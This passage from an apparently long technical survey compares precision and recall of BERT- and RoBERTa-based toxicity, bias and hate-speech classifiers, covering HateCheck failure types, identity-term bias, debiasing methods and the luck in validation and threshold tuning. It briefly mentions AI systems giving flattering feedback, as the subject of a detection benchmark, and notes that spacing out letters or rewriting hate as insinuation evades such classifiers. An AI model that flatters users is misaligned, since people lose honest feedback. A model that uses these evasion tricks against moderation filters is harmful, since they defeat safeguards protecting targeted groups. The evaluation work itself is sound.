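| RoBERTa-base | 0.901 | 0.803 | 0.889 | 0.841 | 89 → 95 |

BERT-base became more conservative, with recall falling 5.7 points, while RoBERTa-base became less conservative, with recall rising 3.8 points. Both changes are larger than the standard deviation between seeds, which was 2.2 to 2.5 points. BERT-large hardly changed, and RoBERTa-large's recall fell from 0.831 to 0.798.

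Chen and colleagues suggest that the highlights encourage more conservative predictions. A model trained to look for loaded words may become less likely to flag sentences whose bias lies in the framing. That would explain the BERT-base result, but not why RoBERTa-base changed in the opposite direction.

If 56% of the sentences are biased, RoBERTa-base's precision and recall with highlights imply a macro F1 of about 0.85, up from 0.84, but Chen and colleagues' main results show a fall from 0.843 to 0.831. The two sets of figures may come from different runs, so the evidence that highlights made RoBERTa-base less conservative is weaker than the evidence that they made BERT-base more conservative.

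### BEADs, where the label changes the direction

Raza and colleagues fine-tuned the same three encoders to detect bias and toxicity, with a threshold of 0.5 for both. All three have higher precision than recall on bias. On toxicity, DistilBERT has equal precision and recall, BERT-large has slightly higher recall than precision, and RoBERTa-large has a recall of 0.88 and a precision of 0.82. Positives make up about half of the test texts in both tasks, so a difference in prevalence can't explain why recall is higher relative to precision on toxicity.

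This comparison depends on which class is coded as 1. Raza and colleagues report scores for whole texts as "0/1" without naming the classes, but in their results for individual words they code "Non-Bias" as 0 and "Bias" as 1. The same coding almost certainly applies to whole texts. If it didn't, BERT-large's figures for biased texts would be 0.83 and 0.88, and it would no longer be conservative.

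On both tasks, DistilBERT flags the fewest texts and RoBERTa-large the most. For every 100 biased texts, DistilBERT flags 88 texts in total, BERT-large 93 and RoBERTa-large 99. For every 100 toxic texts, they flag 100, 101 and 107. On BABE, however, RoBERTa-base flags slightly fewer sentences than BERT-base, so this order is not enough to conclude that larger models or RoBERTa's pretraining make a classifier flag more text.

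### The same encoders on OLID and HateXplain

Mazzoni and Failla's benchmark shows the clearest reversal, because it used the same models and threshold on every dataset. The five Detoxify classifiers are all encoders. According to the model card for Unitary's *unbiased toxic roberta*, the "original" version is based on BERT-base, "unbiased" on RoBERTa-base and "multilingual" on XLM-RoBERTa-base. Unitary built the two small versions from ALBERT.

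The benchmark mainly tests Jev and Laya, which are "System One Models" that take a task description in ordinary language and return a choice or a probability instead of text. The count excludes them because Mazzoni and Failla don't identify them as encoders.

Detoxify scores each post for several categories, such as insult and threat, and Mazzoni and Failla counted a post as flagged if any score was above 0.5. None of the five had been trained on either dataset.

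| Detoxify version | Precision, OLID | Recall, OLID | Precision, HateXplain | Recall, HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (BERT) | 0.763 | 0.556 | 0.502 | 0.659 |
| Original-small (ALBERT) | 0.784 | 0.522 | 0.515 | 0.628 |
| Unbiased (RoBERTa) | 0.810 | 0.535 | 0.499 | 0.646 |
| Unbiased-small (ALBERT) | 0.836 | 0.488 | 0.504 | 0.588 |
| Multilingual (XLM-RoBERTa) | 0.810 | 0.552 | 0.496 | 0.660 |

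Most of the reversal comes from false alarms. The published scores imply that the five encoders flagged 5% to 8% of the inoffensive tweets in OLID, but 42% to 49% of the normal posts in HateXplain. Recall was only about 10 points higher on HateXplain. HateXplain also has a larger share of positives, which by itself would have raised precision.

HateXplain's normal posts may look more toxic, for example because they contain more slurs. Mazzoni and Failla also removed the posts labelled hateful, leaving only offensive and normal ones, which probably made the task harder by taking out the most obvious positives. In any case, these classifiers were conservative on OLID but are not conservative in general.

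### Conspiracy videos

La Rocca and colleagues report two pairs of scores for their RoBERTa classifier. On held-out videos from YouNICon, a labelled dataset in which 36% of the available videos promote conspiracy theories, precision was 0.695 and recall was 0.633. On videos sampled from a much larger collection, precision was 0.455 and recall was 0.333. The count includes only the first pair.

La Rocca and colleagues labelled only videos on which two LLMs, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.3 70B, had disagreed, so, as they warn, the lower scores don't show how well RoBERTa does on YouTube overall. They report a final set of 87 videos, but the scores fit a set of 68, of which 15 were about conspiracy theories. RoBERTa flagged 11 videos, five of them correctly, so it missed ten and raised six false alarms. If misses and false alarms were equally likely, at least ten of the 16 errors would be misses 23%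 of the time.

Even the YouNICon result may be weak evidence about RoBERTa. La Rocca and colleagues cite an earlier RoBERTa-large model with a precision of 0.62 and a recall of 0.75 on the same dataset. They also note that their own model's loss varied considerably during training. A different run, or a different size of the same encoder, could plausibly have reversed the result.

### Classifiers tuned for precision

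Some of the widest gaps between precision and recall are deliberate. *Optimus* adjusted its two BERT classifiers on validation data to reduce false positives, accepting a recall of about 0.60. Tiderman and colleagues wanted only tweets that very probably contained a medical claim, so they raised RoBERTa's threshold to 0.91.

Tiderman and colleagues' precision of 0.80 is based on very few tweets. They chose the threshold and measured the result on the same 300 tweets. Their scores are consistent with a set containing 32 claims, of which RoBERTa found four, with one false positive. Their RoBERTa classifier detects medical claims of any kind, and a separate DistilBERT model classifies whether a claim is biased.

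Tuning can favour recall over precision. Jeon and colleagues' two Ettin encoders, which flag harmful chatbot answers, both have higher recall than precision at thresholds chosen on validation data. The Polish safety classifier Sójka, described in *Bielik Guard* (2026), has a precision of 0.97 to 0.99 and a recall of 0.56 to 0.76 on a collection of toxic prompts, where there is little opportunity for false alarms.

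### What the conservative results have in common

Apart from deliberate tuning, the most common feature of the conservative results is a test set with many positives. None of the 16 comes from a collection with less than about a third. This matters because the number of misses grows with the share of positives, while the number of false alarms shrinks. The two are equal when

share of positives = false-positive rate / (false-positive rate + miss rate)

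With the same error rates, a classifier is conservative only when the share of harmful text is above this break-even share. The DistilBERT prompt filter wrongly blocks 62 of 600 harmless prompts (10.3%) and misses 1,319 of 5,761 harmful ones (22.9%), so its break-even share is 31%. Its precision of 0.986 is high largely because 91% of the test set is harmful. If only 10% of prompts were harmful, its precision would be 0.45.

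| Encoder and dataset | Positives in the test set | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|
| Five Detoxify encoders, OLID | 33% | 8–16% |
| RoBERTa, YouTube videos | 36% | 30% |
| DistilBERT, harmful prompts | 91% | 31% |
| BERT-base, BABE | 56% | 39% |
| BERT-large, BEADs bias | 50% | 39% |
| Five Detoxify encoders, HateXplain | 42% | 50–59% |
| RoBERTa-large, BEADs toxicity | 50% | 61% |

Toxic comments make up 7.6% of Yue's news comments, which is below the break-even share for all 26 results. If their error rates stayed the same, none of these classifiers would be conservative on those comments.

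Error rates do change, though. Harmless comments on a real service may be easier to recognise than those in a benchmark, and training on rare positives can make a model more reluctant to flag. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of fan communities for romance video games, tested COLD, a ready-made Chinese detector, on posts from the social network Weibo, about 11% of which were toxic. COLD had a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.20, while Google's Perspective had a precision of 0.37 and a recall of 0.58 on the same posts. So a low share of positives doesn't determine whether precision or recall will be higher.

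The other shared feature is the bias label, which accounts for six of the 16 conservative results and none of the nine with higher recall. In BEADs, each encoder is also more conservative on bias than on toxicity. This fits the idea that many biased texts lack an obvious sign such as a slur. But the six results come from only two datasets, both split about evenly between biased and unbiased texts. By contrast, in an earlier BERT study of news, cited in *Improved Models for Media Bias Detection and Subcategorization* (2024), recall was higher than precision for bias in the choice of words (0.39 and 0.29). For bias in the choice of information, the two were almost equal, with precision at 0.44 and recall at 0.43.

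## Which texts are missed and which are wrongly flagged

Encoder classifiers often miss hostility that is implied, coded or misspelled. They also flag harmless texts that mention an identity group, repeat a slur, or quote hate in order to condemn it. Many of these errors come from shortcuts, such as relying on the word "deport" to recognise hate. An overall recall figure does not show these errors, because a classifier can miss most hateful texts of one kind and still flag most harmless texts of another.

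### HateCheck

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote the 3,728 short test cases in *HateCheck* to find out which kinds of text a classifier gets wrong. They chose which kinds to test based on earlier research and interviews with 21 staff at organisations that deal with online hate. The cases form 29 tests, 18 of hateful text and 11 of harmless text that resembles it. For example, "I love immigrants" is the harmless counterpart of "I hate immigrants". Five annotators checked every case, and the researchers removed any that fewer than four labelled as intended.

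They then fine-tuned BERT-base on two tweet datasets, named here after their lead authors. The Davidson set is the 24,783 tweets that Alve and colleagues also used, and the Founta set has about 100,000. About 5% to 6% of each set is hateful, and both training runs used class weights. The two classifiers had almost the same macro F1 on held-out tweets from their own datasets, 0.708 and 0.703. The table shows the share of HateCheck cases each got right.

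| Kind of text | Example | BERT, Davidson | BERT, Founta |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hateful** | | | |
| Dehumanising statement | "[group] are scum" | 91% | 81% |
| Implied hostility | "[group] belong in a zoo" | 71% | 61% |
| Hateful use of a slur | "You are just a [slur] to me" | 60% | 41% |
| Numbers in place of letters | "sh1t" | 48% | 44% |
| Spaces between letters | "k i l l" | 44% | 38% |
| **Harmless** | | | |
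| Swearing at nobody | | 99% | 100% |
| Neutral mention of a group | "I live with two [group]" | 21% | 59% |
| Praise of a group | "I love [group]" | 22% | 53% |
| Reclaimed slur | | 40% | 33% |
| Condemnation that quotes hate | "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful" | 27% | 33% |
| Negated hate | "No [group] deserves to die" | 13% | 12% |

Over all the tests, the Davidson classifier had more false alarms (about 750) than misses (about 630). The Founta classifier was conservative, with more misses (about 880) than false alarms (about 600). The two classifiers had the same network and were given the same test, and differed only in their training data.

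The errors also depend on which group a sentence mentions. HateCheck inserts each of seven groups into 421 sentence templates. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) counts 325 of these templates as hateful and 96 as harmless. When the group was women, the Davidson classifier labelled only 35% of the 421 sentences correctly, so it must have missed at least 178 of the 325 hateful ones. For the other six groups, it labelled 69% to 74% correctly, which is less than the 77% it would have got by flagging everything. The Founta classifier missed at least 169 of the 325 hateful sentences about disabled people.

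### Harmless texts that contain suspicious words

A classifier can also learn to treat the name of an identity group as a sign of toxicity, if most training comments that mention the group are toxic. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, measured this effect in DistilBERT, fine-tuned on 160,000 comments, about 8% of them toxic. Its overall AUROC was 0.940, meaning that a toxic comment scored higher than a harmless one about 94% of the time. But a toxic comment that mentioned no identity group scored higher than a harmless comment that mentioned black people only 76% of the time. The figure was 78% for mentions of white people, 80% for gay or lesbian people and 91% for Christians.

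One comment labelled harmless, "His skin is white like the Clintons," got a score of 0.91. Another contains the phrase "Nazi scum", which some moderators would call toxic, so flagging it was not clearly a mistake.

Negated and quoted hate are difficult to classify because they contain nearly all the words of the hateful version. BERT's attention can connect "no" with "deserves to die", but the model learns to use that connection only if the fine-tuning data has enough such sentences. One of Röttger and colleagues' interviewees had seen moderation systems flag people for quoting someone to call that person out.

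A reclaimed slur can be friendly between members of a group and hateful from an outsider, but the classifier receives only the text, which often doesn't show whether the speaker belongs to the group. How it labels a particular slur depends on its training data. The Founta classifier flagged all 19 reclaimed uses of the n-word, while the Davidson classifier flagged two. However, the Davidson classifier flagged every reclaimed use of "queer" and of two other anti-gay slurs.

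A likely reason is that the Davidson dataset has a separate class for offensive tweets, which Röttger and colleagues merged with the harmless ones. If a slur is common in that class, the classifier learns that the slur is not a sign of hate. This would also explain why both classifiers did so well on swearing, since the Founta dataset has a similar class for abusive tweets.

Swearing is harder to classify when it's aimed at someone. The two classifiers got 28% and 55% right on abuse of individuals that had nothing to do with a protected group, such as "You make me sick". This kind of text is common on real platforms. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from a single day and scored them with automatic classifiers. Google's Perspective did best among the classifiers that give scores.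 Of the 0.5% of tweets it scored highest, 38% were offensive but not hateful. HateCheck can't be used to estimate a figure like this, because the number of cases in each test doesn't reflect how common that kind of text is.

Classifiers wrongly flag text in African American English because their training labels are biased. Annotators recruited online are more likely than experts to call a tweet abusive, especially if it is in this dialect, and a classifier trained on their labels learns to do the same.

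### Hostile texts without the usual words

Classifiers miss some harmful texts because altered spelling changes how the tokenizer splits words. BERT's tokenizer keeps "kill" as one token, which appears in many threats in the training data, but splits "k i l l" into four separate letters. People can still read the word, so this is an easy way to avoid a filter. Perspective caught 74% of the hateful texts with added spaces, compared with 44% and 38% for the two BERT classifiers, so classifiers don't have to miss most of these texts.

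Text that implies hostility may contain no suspicious words. For *SoftHateBench*, Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) used an LLM to rewrite 4,745 openly or indirectly hateful posts in three steps. The first version replaces the attack with an argument that combines a widely shared value with a claim about the group. For example, a reader told that "Groups that increase crime harm the community" and "[group] increase crime in our town" is left to conclude that the group should go. The second version also replaces the group's name with a coded term. The third turns the argument into a social media post with disclaimers and insinuations. The table shows the share of each version that three encoders flagged.

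| Encoder | Original post | Argument | Coded group name | Insinuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateBERT (IMSyPP) | 77.9% | 38.0% | 30.4% | 17.0% |
| HateRoBERTa | 68.9% | 12.3% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| HateBERT (GroNLP) | 25.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last encoder missed most of the original posts too, so we can learn little about implied hostility from its results. The other two lost at least half of their recall when the hostility was expressed as an argument.

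Some of the misses are debatable. Three annotators checked a sample and, by majority vote, judged 85% of the arguments hostile but only 64% of the insinuations. The benchmark's main test also has no harmless texts, so a classifier that flagged everything would get a perfect score.

Su and colleagues believe the models miss these insinuations because they don't infer the unstated step in the argument. Adding that step to the prompt raised the share of insinuations flagged by the LLM Qwen3-4B from 23% to 92%. But the added step is an openly hostile sentence, such as "[group] harm our community", so the improvement may only show that the model detects open hostility.

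Sarcasm is harder to test. Röttger and colleagues left humour out of HateCheck because whether a joke is hateful depends on the reader's values. They also left out texts that need context, so HateCheck can't measure the errors classifiers make when they don't see earlier messages, such as missing harm spread over several turns of a conversation.

### Later HateCheck scores

*A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025) ran popular ready-made classifiers on HateCheck. The table compares four of them with the two original BERT classifiers. The false-alarm rates of the four are calculated from their precision and recall.

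| Encoder | Hateful texts missed | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, Davidson tweets | 25% | 64% |
| BERT, Founta tweets | 35% | 52% |
| DistilRoBERTa Hateful Speech | 41% | 48% |
| Twitter RoBERTa Large Hate | 50% | 12% |
| IMSyPP Hate Speech | 13% | 51% |
| Facebook's RoBERTa | 3% | 8% |

Twitter RoBERTa misses about half of the hateful cases in HateCheck (recall 0.497), but about 90% of the cases it flags are hateful (precision 0.898). IMSyPP misses far fewer hateful cases (recall 0.866), but more of its flags are wrong (precision 0.790). Because 69% of the cases are hateful, flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.81. Twitter RoBERTa and DistilRoBERTa score well below that, at 0.64 and 0.65.

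Facebook's RoBERTa does so much better because of its training data, which *Learning from the Worst* (2020) describes. In each of four rounds, people wrote texts to fool a classifier, and the researchers then retrained it on those texts. After the second round, the classifier recognised 91% of HateCheck's hateful texts but only 67% of the harmless ones. *Hatevolution* (2025) reports macro F1 scores on HateCheck of 0.62, 0.83, 0.92 and 0.95 after the four successive rounds.

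Röttger and colleagues couldn't tell whether BERT's failures came from its training data or its design. The rise to 0.95 suggests that the training data was the cause, since RoBERTa has the same kind of network as BERT. But on texts written to fool classifiers, the fourth-round model's macro F1 was only 0.81, no better than the third-round model's. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good HateCheck score shows only that a classifier lacks certain weaknesses.

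Later test suites cover more languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten but leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalent. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) added 13,579 checked cases in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. The LLMs tested on it had the most trouble with slang and also struggled with replies that condemn hate.

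In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), all three LLMs also had their highest error rates on the English test, from 77% to 94%, on text that quotes hate to condemn it. Switching to an LLM therefore doesn't necessarily fix this weakness.

### Reweighting groups and setting separate thresholds

Surana tried to reduce the identity errors by giving more weight to training comments from rare combinations of group and label. The model then ranked harmless comments about white people below toxic comments that mention no group 88% of the time, up from 78%. But it ranked toxic comments about white people above harmless comments that mention no group 83% of the time, down from 95%.

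The reweighting also raised the share of harmless comments about white people that scored above 0.9, from 0.5% to 10.4%. A service that automatically removes only the highest-scoring comments would therefore delete more harmless ones. At the default threshold, the extra errors fell for comments about Muslims and gay people but rose for comments about black and white people.

Another training method, Group DRO, puts more weight on whichever group currently has the highest loss. It made calibration about equal across groups, but only by making it much worse overall. The average gap between scores and frequencies rose from 0.013 to 0.134.

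Setting a separate threshold for each group hardly helped. With one threshold for everyone, the error rate on comments about white people was 19.9 percentage points higher than on comments without an identity mention. Separate thresholds reduced this difference only to 19.7 points, and for comments about Muslims the difference grew from 9.3 to 11.2 points. Most harmless comments already scored near 0, and the few with very high scores were mixed in with toxic ones, so no threshold could separate the two.

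Sending uncertain cases to a person worked better overall. When the ordinary classifier decided only the 70% of comments it was most confident about, its error rate fell from 5.4% to 0.75%. On comments about white people, however, it was still 11 points higher than on comments without an identity mention, because many of those errors were confident ones. (The test set had only 276 such comments.)

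### Removing dialect from RoBERTa

In *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (2020, posted online in 2025), Iftimie and Zinn tried to make RoBERTa ignore dialect. They used the Founta tweets and a separate program that estimated whether each tweet was closer to African American or white-aligned English.

Both methods add a second output layer that predicts the dialect from RoBERTa's summary of the tweet. The alternating method first trains this layer to predict the dialect, then changes RoBERTa so that the layer does no better than chance, and repeats the two steps. The gradient method does both steps at once. It reverses the sign of the dialect layer's gradient before passing it to RoBERTa, which pushes RoBERTa towards summaries that make the dialect harder to predict.

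Neither method had much effect when the training data kept its original mix of labels, in which African American English tweets were labeled "abusive" more often. The researchers then gave both dialects the same mix of labels. The table shows false-positive rates for two of the four labels.

| Training method | "Abusive", African American English | "Abusive", white-aligned English | "Hateful", African American English | "Hateful", white-aligned English | Overall accuracy |
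|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.7% | 4.9% | 1.5% | 2.3% | 77.7% |
| Alternating | 8.6% | 4.7% | 4.4% | 5.8% | 77.0% |
| Gradient | 8.6% | 5.9% | 3.4% | 3.0% | 74.9% |

With both methods, RoBERTa wrongly labeled African American English tweets as abusive less often, by about 2 points, but wrongly labeled them as hateful more often, by 2 to 3 points, which is arguably a worse mistake. Both methods also caused more false alarms on white-aligned tweets, which accounts for part of the narrower gap between the two groups. When Iftimie and Zinn merged "abusive" and "hateful" into one class, the gains disappeared.

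The test may understate the problem because the same annotators labeled both the training and test data. If they wrongly labeled a test tweet as abusive, the test counts the classifier as correct when it flags that tweet.

### Swapping identities in the training data

An option that takes less computation is to leave the classifiers unchanged and correct their scores. In *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble*, Sturman, Joshi and colleagues (2024) fed the scores of three existing classifiers, including Detoxify, into a small model with roughly a thousand parameters. They trained this model on texts and copies of those texts with other identity groups swapped in, and gave more weight to groups on which a first version had done badly.

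For hate, the variance in scores between such copies fell by 66%. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance over all thresholds, fell by 1.8% on the original test set and rose by 13.9% on a test set with swapped identities. The score for a question about how to advise someone coming out as gay fell from 0.50 to 0.02. The score for a request for a letter threatening Latinos rose from 0.11 to 0.94, so the method corrected some misses as well as false alarms.

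The 13.9% gain may not carry over to ordinary text, because the researchers made the swapped test texts in much the same way as the training texts. Swapped texts also shouldn't always get equal scores. Sturman and colleagues note that asking for a "cool LGBTQ+ bar" is harmless, while asking for a "cool straight bar" could be exclusionary. They removed 43 such texts from about 16,000. Low variance alone doesn't show that a model classifies well, since a model that gave every text the same score would have zero variance.

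### Biased wording in medical teaching materials

A classifier for biased text can make a similar mistake with whole topics, flagging a sentence because it's about race or sex rather than because of what it claims. *Reducing Biases towards Minoritized Populations in Medical Curricular Content via Artificial Intelligence* (Salavati, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes the BRICC project, which faced this problem in 12,647 pages of medical teaching materials. The project's annotators marked a sentence as biased because it said, without a source, that a disease was rarer but often deadlier in "patients of color". A passage saying that emergency doctors prescribe fewer opioids to African Americans cited a source and counted as unbiased. Both link race to medicine, and a classifier that reads one excerpt can't check whether the evidence supports the claim.

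To keep the classifier from relying on topic, Salavati and colleagues used unbiased excerpts that also mention race, sex, age or another social category. They extracted 4,391 of these automatically and added others that annotators had reviewed. They trained DistilBERT with different selections of these excerpts and tested each version on the same test set.

| Unbiased excerpts used in training | Precision | Recall | Flags per 100 biased excerpts |
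|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically extracted only | 0.314 | 0.925 | 295 |
| Plus reviewed excerpts that link a social category to a disease | 0.335 | 0.893 | 267 |
| Plus excerpts marked for other problems, such as outdated terms | 0.504 | 0.812 | 161 |

Most of the gain in precision came from the last group. Without those excerpts, the classifier probably treated any clumsy wording about a social category as bias. None of the three versions is conservative. This suits the project, because medical experts are supposed to review every flag and reject the false alarms. (The researchers trained only the new output layers and left DistilBERT itself unchanged, so full fine-tuning might give different results.)

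The best version for the experts depends on how much time they have. For every 100 biased excerpts, they would read 295 flagged excerpts to find about 92 with the first version, or 161 to find 81 with the last. Finding the 11 additional biased excerpts therefore means reading 134 more flagged ones, but experts who review only flagged excerpts would otherwise miss them.

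## How tuning on validation data changes the reported result

A classifier's score on its validation set is usually too high, because its developers used the same texts to choose it. The chosen version is often better than the rejected ones, but part of its lead comes from luck on those texts and disappears on new texts. Tuning the threshold can change a result even more. In one Polish study, tuning raised a classifier's macro F1 by 20 points but also made it flag every harmless text as crime.

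### What developers choose on validation data

Developers make at least five choices with validation data, and each can raise the score on that data without making the classifier better.

- The stopping point. Dodge and colleagues tested BERT-large on validation data once, three times or 30 times per run, and its expected best score was higher with more tests. Neighbouring checkpoints make many of the same mistakes, so 30 of them leave less room for luck than 30 separate runs.
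- Hyperparameters, such as the learning rate. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, tried 62 combinations for a Polish safety classifier of the same name. The more combinations a team tries, the more likely it is that one of them suits the validation texts by accident.
- The seed. Runs that differ only in their seed use the same method, so the best run's score overstates what someone else would get by repeating the method once.
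- The encoder. Oguntade compared six encoders for detecting polarising posts. Even if all six were equally good, one of them would come first.
- The threshold. A search for the best F1 adapts to the scores of the few positives near the threshold, so it is least reliable for rare labels.

The measure developers use for these choices can also determine whether the classifier is conservative. In the earlier example of 1,000 texts with accurate scores, choosing the threshold by accuracy makes the classifier conservative, while choosing it by F1 makes the same model flag more texts than there are positives.

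### How much of the best run's lead is luck

Suppose a developer trains the same encoder with 20 seeds, and the validation scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.015. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best run should score about 0.028 above the average run, even though the runs differ only in their seed.

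| Runs | Expected lead of the best run over the average |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.017 |
| 20 | 0.028 |
| 100 | 0.038 |

If a paper reports the best of 20 runs for its own model and a single run for a competing model, its own model starts with an advantage of almost 3 points, which is more than the usual gap between BERT and RoBERTa.

Some of the lead can be real, because one run may have learned the task better than another. How much is real depends on the size of the validation set. Say it has 400 texts, and two equally good runs disagree on 9% of them, as Du and Nguyen's BERT-large runs did on average. Each disagreement favours one run or the other at random, so luck alone gives the difference between their accuracies a standard deviation of

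√(0.09 / 400) = 0.015

For a single run, luck then accounts for half of the variance between seeds, so about half of the best run's lead, or 0.014, should disappear on new texts. With 4,000 validation texts and the same spread of scores, only about 0.001 would disappear.

Searching over seeds can change which encoder scores higher. Dodge and colleagues ran BERT-large 625 times on a paraphrase task, and the best run scored 91.4 on the validation set, above RoBERTa's published score of 90.9. The set has only 409 sentence pairs, so this lead amounts to two or three pairs. The expected best score was still rising at their largest number of runs.

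Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, considers it safe to choose the best seed on validation data, because a seed is a hyperparameter like any other. He considers it risky to use a single fixed seed, which can understate what a model can do, or to compare two models by varying only their seeds, which ignores how each would perform with other hyperparameters. Of the 85 language-processing papers he examined, 48 did one or the other.

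His advice suits someone who will use the saved model itself, as long as the final score comes from a separate test set. Anyone who plans to retrain the model on other data won't get the same lucky run, so the average and spread over seeds are more useful to them.

*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a way to measure the luck in choosing a checkpoint. The researchers split the labelled examples into two halves, choose a checkpoint on one half and score it on both. If its gain is larger on the half used to choose it, the difference is how much reusing those examples inflated the gain. Choosing a checkpoint by how much the checkpoints agree requires no labels, but it still uses information from the examples.

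### When the validation ranking reverses

In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three encoders to flag AI-written text. They trained each on the same 1.55 million texts, with the same hyperparameters and seed. They ran the final test on the hidden part of RAID, a public benchmark whose organisers withhold the labels for that part. The main measure was recall at a threshold where 1% of human-written texts are wrongly flagged.

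| Encoder | Validation recall at 1% false positives | Hidden-test recall at 1% | Hidden-test recall at 5% | Hidden-test AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 76.1% | 90.5% | 96.8% | 0.991 |
| RoBERTa-large | 85.3% | 71.2% | 87.1% | 0.943 |

RoBERTa led BERT by 9 points on validation data but trailed it by 19 on the hidden test, so a team choosing between the two on validation data would have picked the wrong one. DeBERTaV3-large beat both on the hidden test, with a recall of 96.6%.

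Recall at 1% false positives is part of the problem because it depends on the scores of the highest-scoring 1% of human texts, and a small change in those scores can change recall a lot. When Mady and colleagues trained one version of their detector with three seeds, its hidden-test recall varied by 10.7 points. RoBERTa's validation recall also had a confidence interval 15.7 points wide, so its nine-point lead was weak evidence.

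RoBERTa's failure on the hidden test was larger than that, and it came mainly from certain kinds of text. Its AUROC was almost perfect on recipes but only 0.656 on scientific abstracts. On books it ranked most texts correctly, but its recall was only 35% at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 99% at a 5% rate. With one run per encoder, the study can't show whether RoBERTa is generally worse at this task or had a bad run.

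The mix of texts in the validation set also affects the result. In an earlier version of the detector, one dataset made up 63% of the validation texts but only about 34% of the training texts. Training therefore stopped at a point that suited that dataset, and accuracy on AI-written summaries, translations and paraphrases fell from 84.0% to 81.2%. A version with matching proportions reached 85.3%, though its additional training data may explain part of the recovery.

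Górski and colleagues report another reversal, among three ways of training Baszta. The ordinary method had the lowest macro F1 on validation data, at 0.911. A version with class weights and one that averaged all the token vectors instead of using the CLS vector both scored 0.914. On Gadzi Język, a set of 520 toxic Polish prompts, the order was reversed, with the ordinary method at 0.699, the class-weighted version at 0.656 and the averaging version at 0.606.

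The validation scores were probably too close to choose between the three methods. They differ by less than 0.3 points, and the 95% interval for the 0.699 runs from 0.493 to 0.797. Even if the rankings on familiar and unfamiliar text were unrelated, one would be the exact reverse of the other one time in six. The paper presents the reversal as strong evidence that improving a classifier on familiar text can make it worse on unfamiliar text, but these results are too uncertain to support that.

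### Thresholds fitted to a few positives

Lipton and colleagues describe how a search for the best F1 can go wrong on a small validation set. Take a worthless classifier that scores texts at random, in a collection where 7.6% are positives. Its best strategy is to flag everything, for an F1 of 0.14. In a sample of 100 texts, however, there's a 7.6% chance that the highest-scoring text happens to be a positive. Flagging only that text then gives an F1 of about 0.21, so the search sets a very high threshold and the classifier will flag almost nothing. This mistake is possible when the number of texts is below

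(1 − b) / b²

where b is the share of positives. The limit is 160 texts at a prevalence of 7.6% and 9,900 at 1%. A useful classifier is less vulnerable, but the formula shows why rare labels need so much validation data.

*On the Use of Unrealistic Predictions in Hundreds of Papers* (2021) also warns that fitting a separate threshold for each label easily overfits when positives are rare. If a label's best validation F1 is below a preset minimum, the paper describes a safeguard in which the developer sets the threshold to the highest score the classifier gives that label in the validation data, so the classifier very rarely assigns it.

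The same paper criticises studies that tell the classifier how many labels each test item has. This information isn't available in practice, and using it hides any tendency to flag too little. If every item gets the correct number of labels, pooled precision and recall are always equal.

Oguntade's polarisation study shows how large the gains from threshold tuning can look. The task was to identify the target of a polarising post, using five labels such as politics, religion, and gender or sexuality. The search first tried 13 shared thresholds from 0.20 to 0.80, then adjusted each label's threshold in steps of 0.01. The rarest label had 72 positives among 3,222 English posts, so a validation set with a fifth of the posts would contain about 14 of them.

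| Language | Encoder | Validation macro F1 at 0.5 | Validation macro F1 after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Multilingual DistilBERT | 0.245 | 0.464 |
| English | AfriBERTa | 0.330 | 0.437 |
| Swahili | AfriBERTa | 0.132 | 0.556 |
| Swahili | SwahBERT | 0.210 | 0.325 |

Tuning added 11 to 42 points and changed which encoder came first in both languages. The Swahili reversal holds even if the tuned SwahBERT scored 0.5325, as the paper's text says, instead of 0.325. *sigmoidF1* (2021) warns that the choice of thresholds can determine which model ranks first.

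On the official test, macro F1 was 0.341 for English, 12 points below the best tuned validation score, and 0.498 for Swahili, 6 points below. Most of the Swahili gain from tuning seems to have carried over to the test, since 0.498 is still far above either untuned score. How much of the English gain carried over depends on which encoder produced the official result, because 0.341 is 10 points above DistilBERT's untuned validation score but only 1 point above AfriBERTa's.

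Oguntade attributes the drop to a difference between the training and test posts, and elsewhere to thresholds that overfit the validation data. Results on the simpler task of deciding whether a post is polarising support the second explanation. That task involved no threshold tuning, and the English score was 0.803 on validation data and 0.815 on the test data. But positive examples are also much more common in that task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning. The paper doesn't report a test score at the default threshold, which would have isolated it.

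Tuning doesn't always improve even the reported score. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tests Jev, one of the models in Mazzoni and Failla's study, on benchmarks of misbehaviour by AI systems. On benchmarks with validated labels, thresholds fitted by cross-validation changed F1 by a median of only 0.008, and thresholds fitted to ten labels lowered it by 0.025. On a benchmark of flattering feedback with 30 positives among 217 examples, the fitted threshold lowered F1 from 0.390 to 0.327.

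On a related benchmark, where 82% of the examples are positives, the fitted threshold raised F1 from 0.640 to 0.901, the same score that flagging every example would give.

With plenty of validation data, a fixed threshold can work well. Mady and colleagues chose a fixed threshold on validation data and compared it with the best possible threshold for each of four datasets. In 18 of 24 comparisons, its balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of negatives left unflagged) was less than a point below the best possible. The other six all involved AI rewrites of human texts, where the average loss was 4 points and the largest nearly 14. *Multiclass threshold-based classification* (2025) likewise found that, on the dataset whose class shares differed most between validation and test, tuned thresholds did worse than picking the highest-scoring class.

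### Sójka on two test sets

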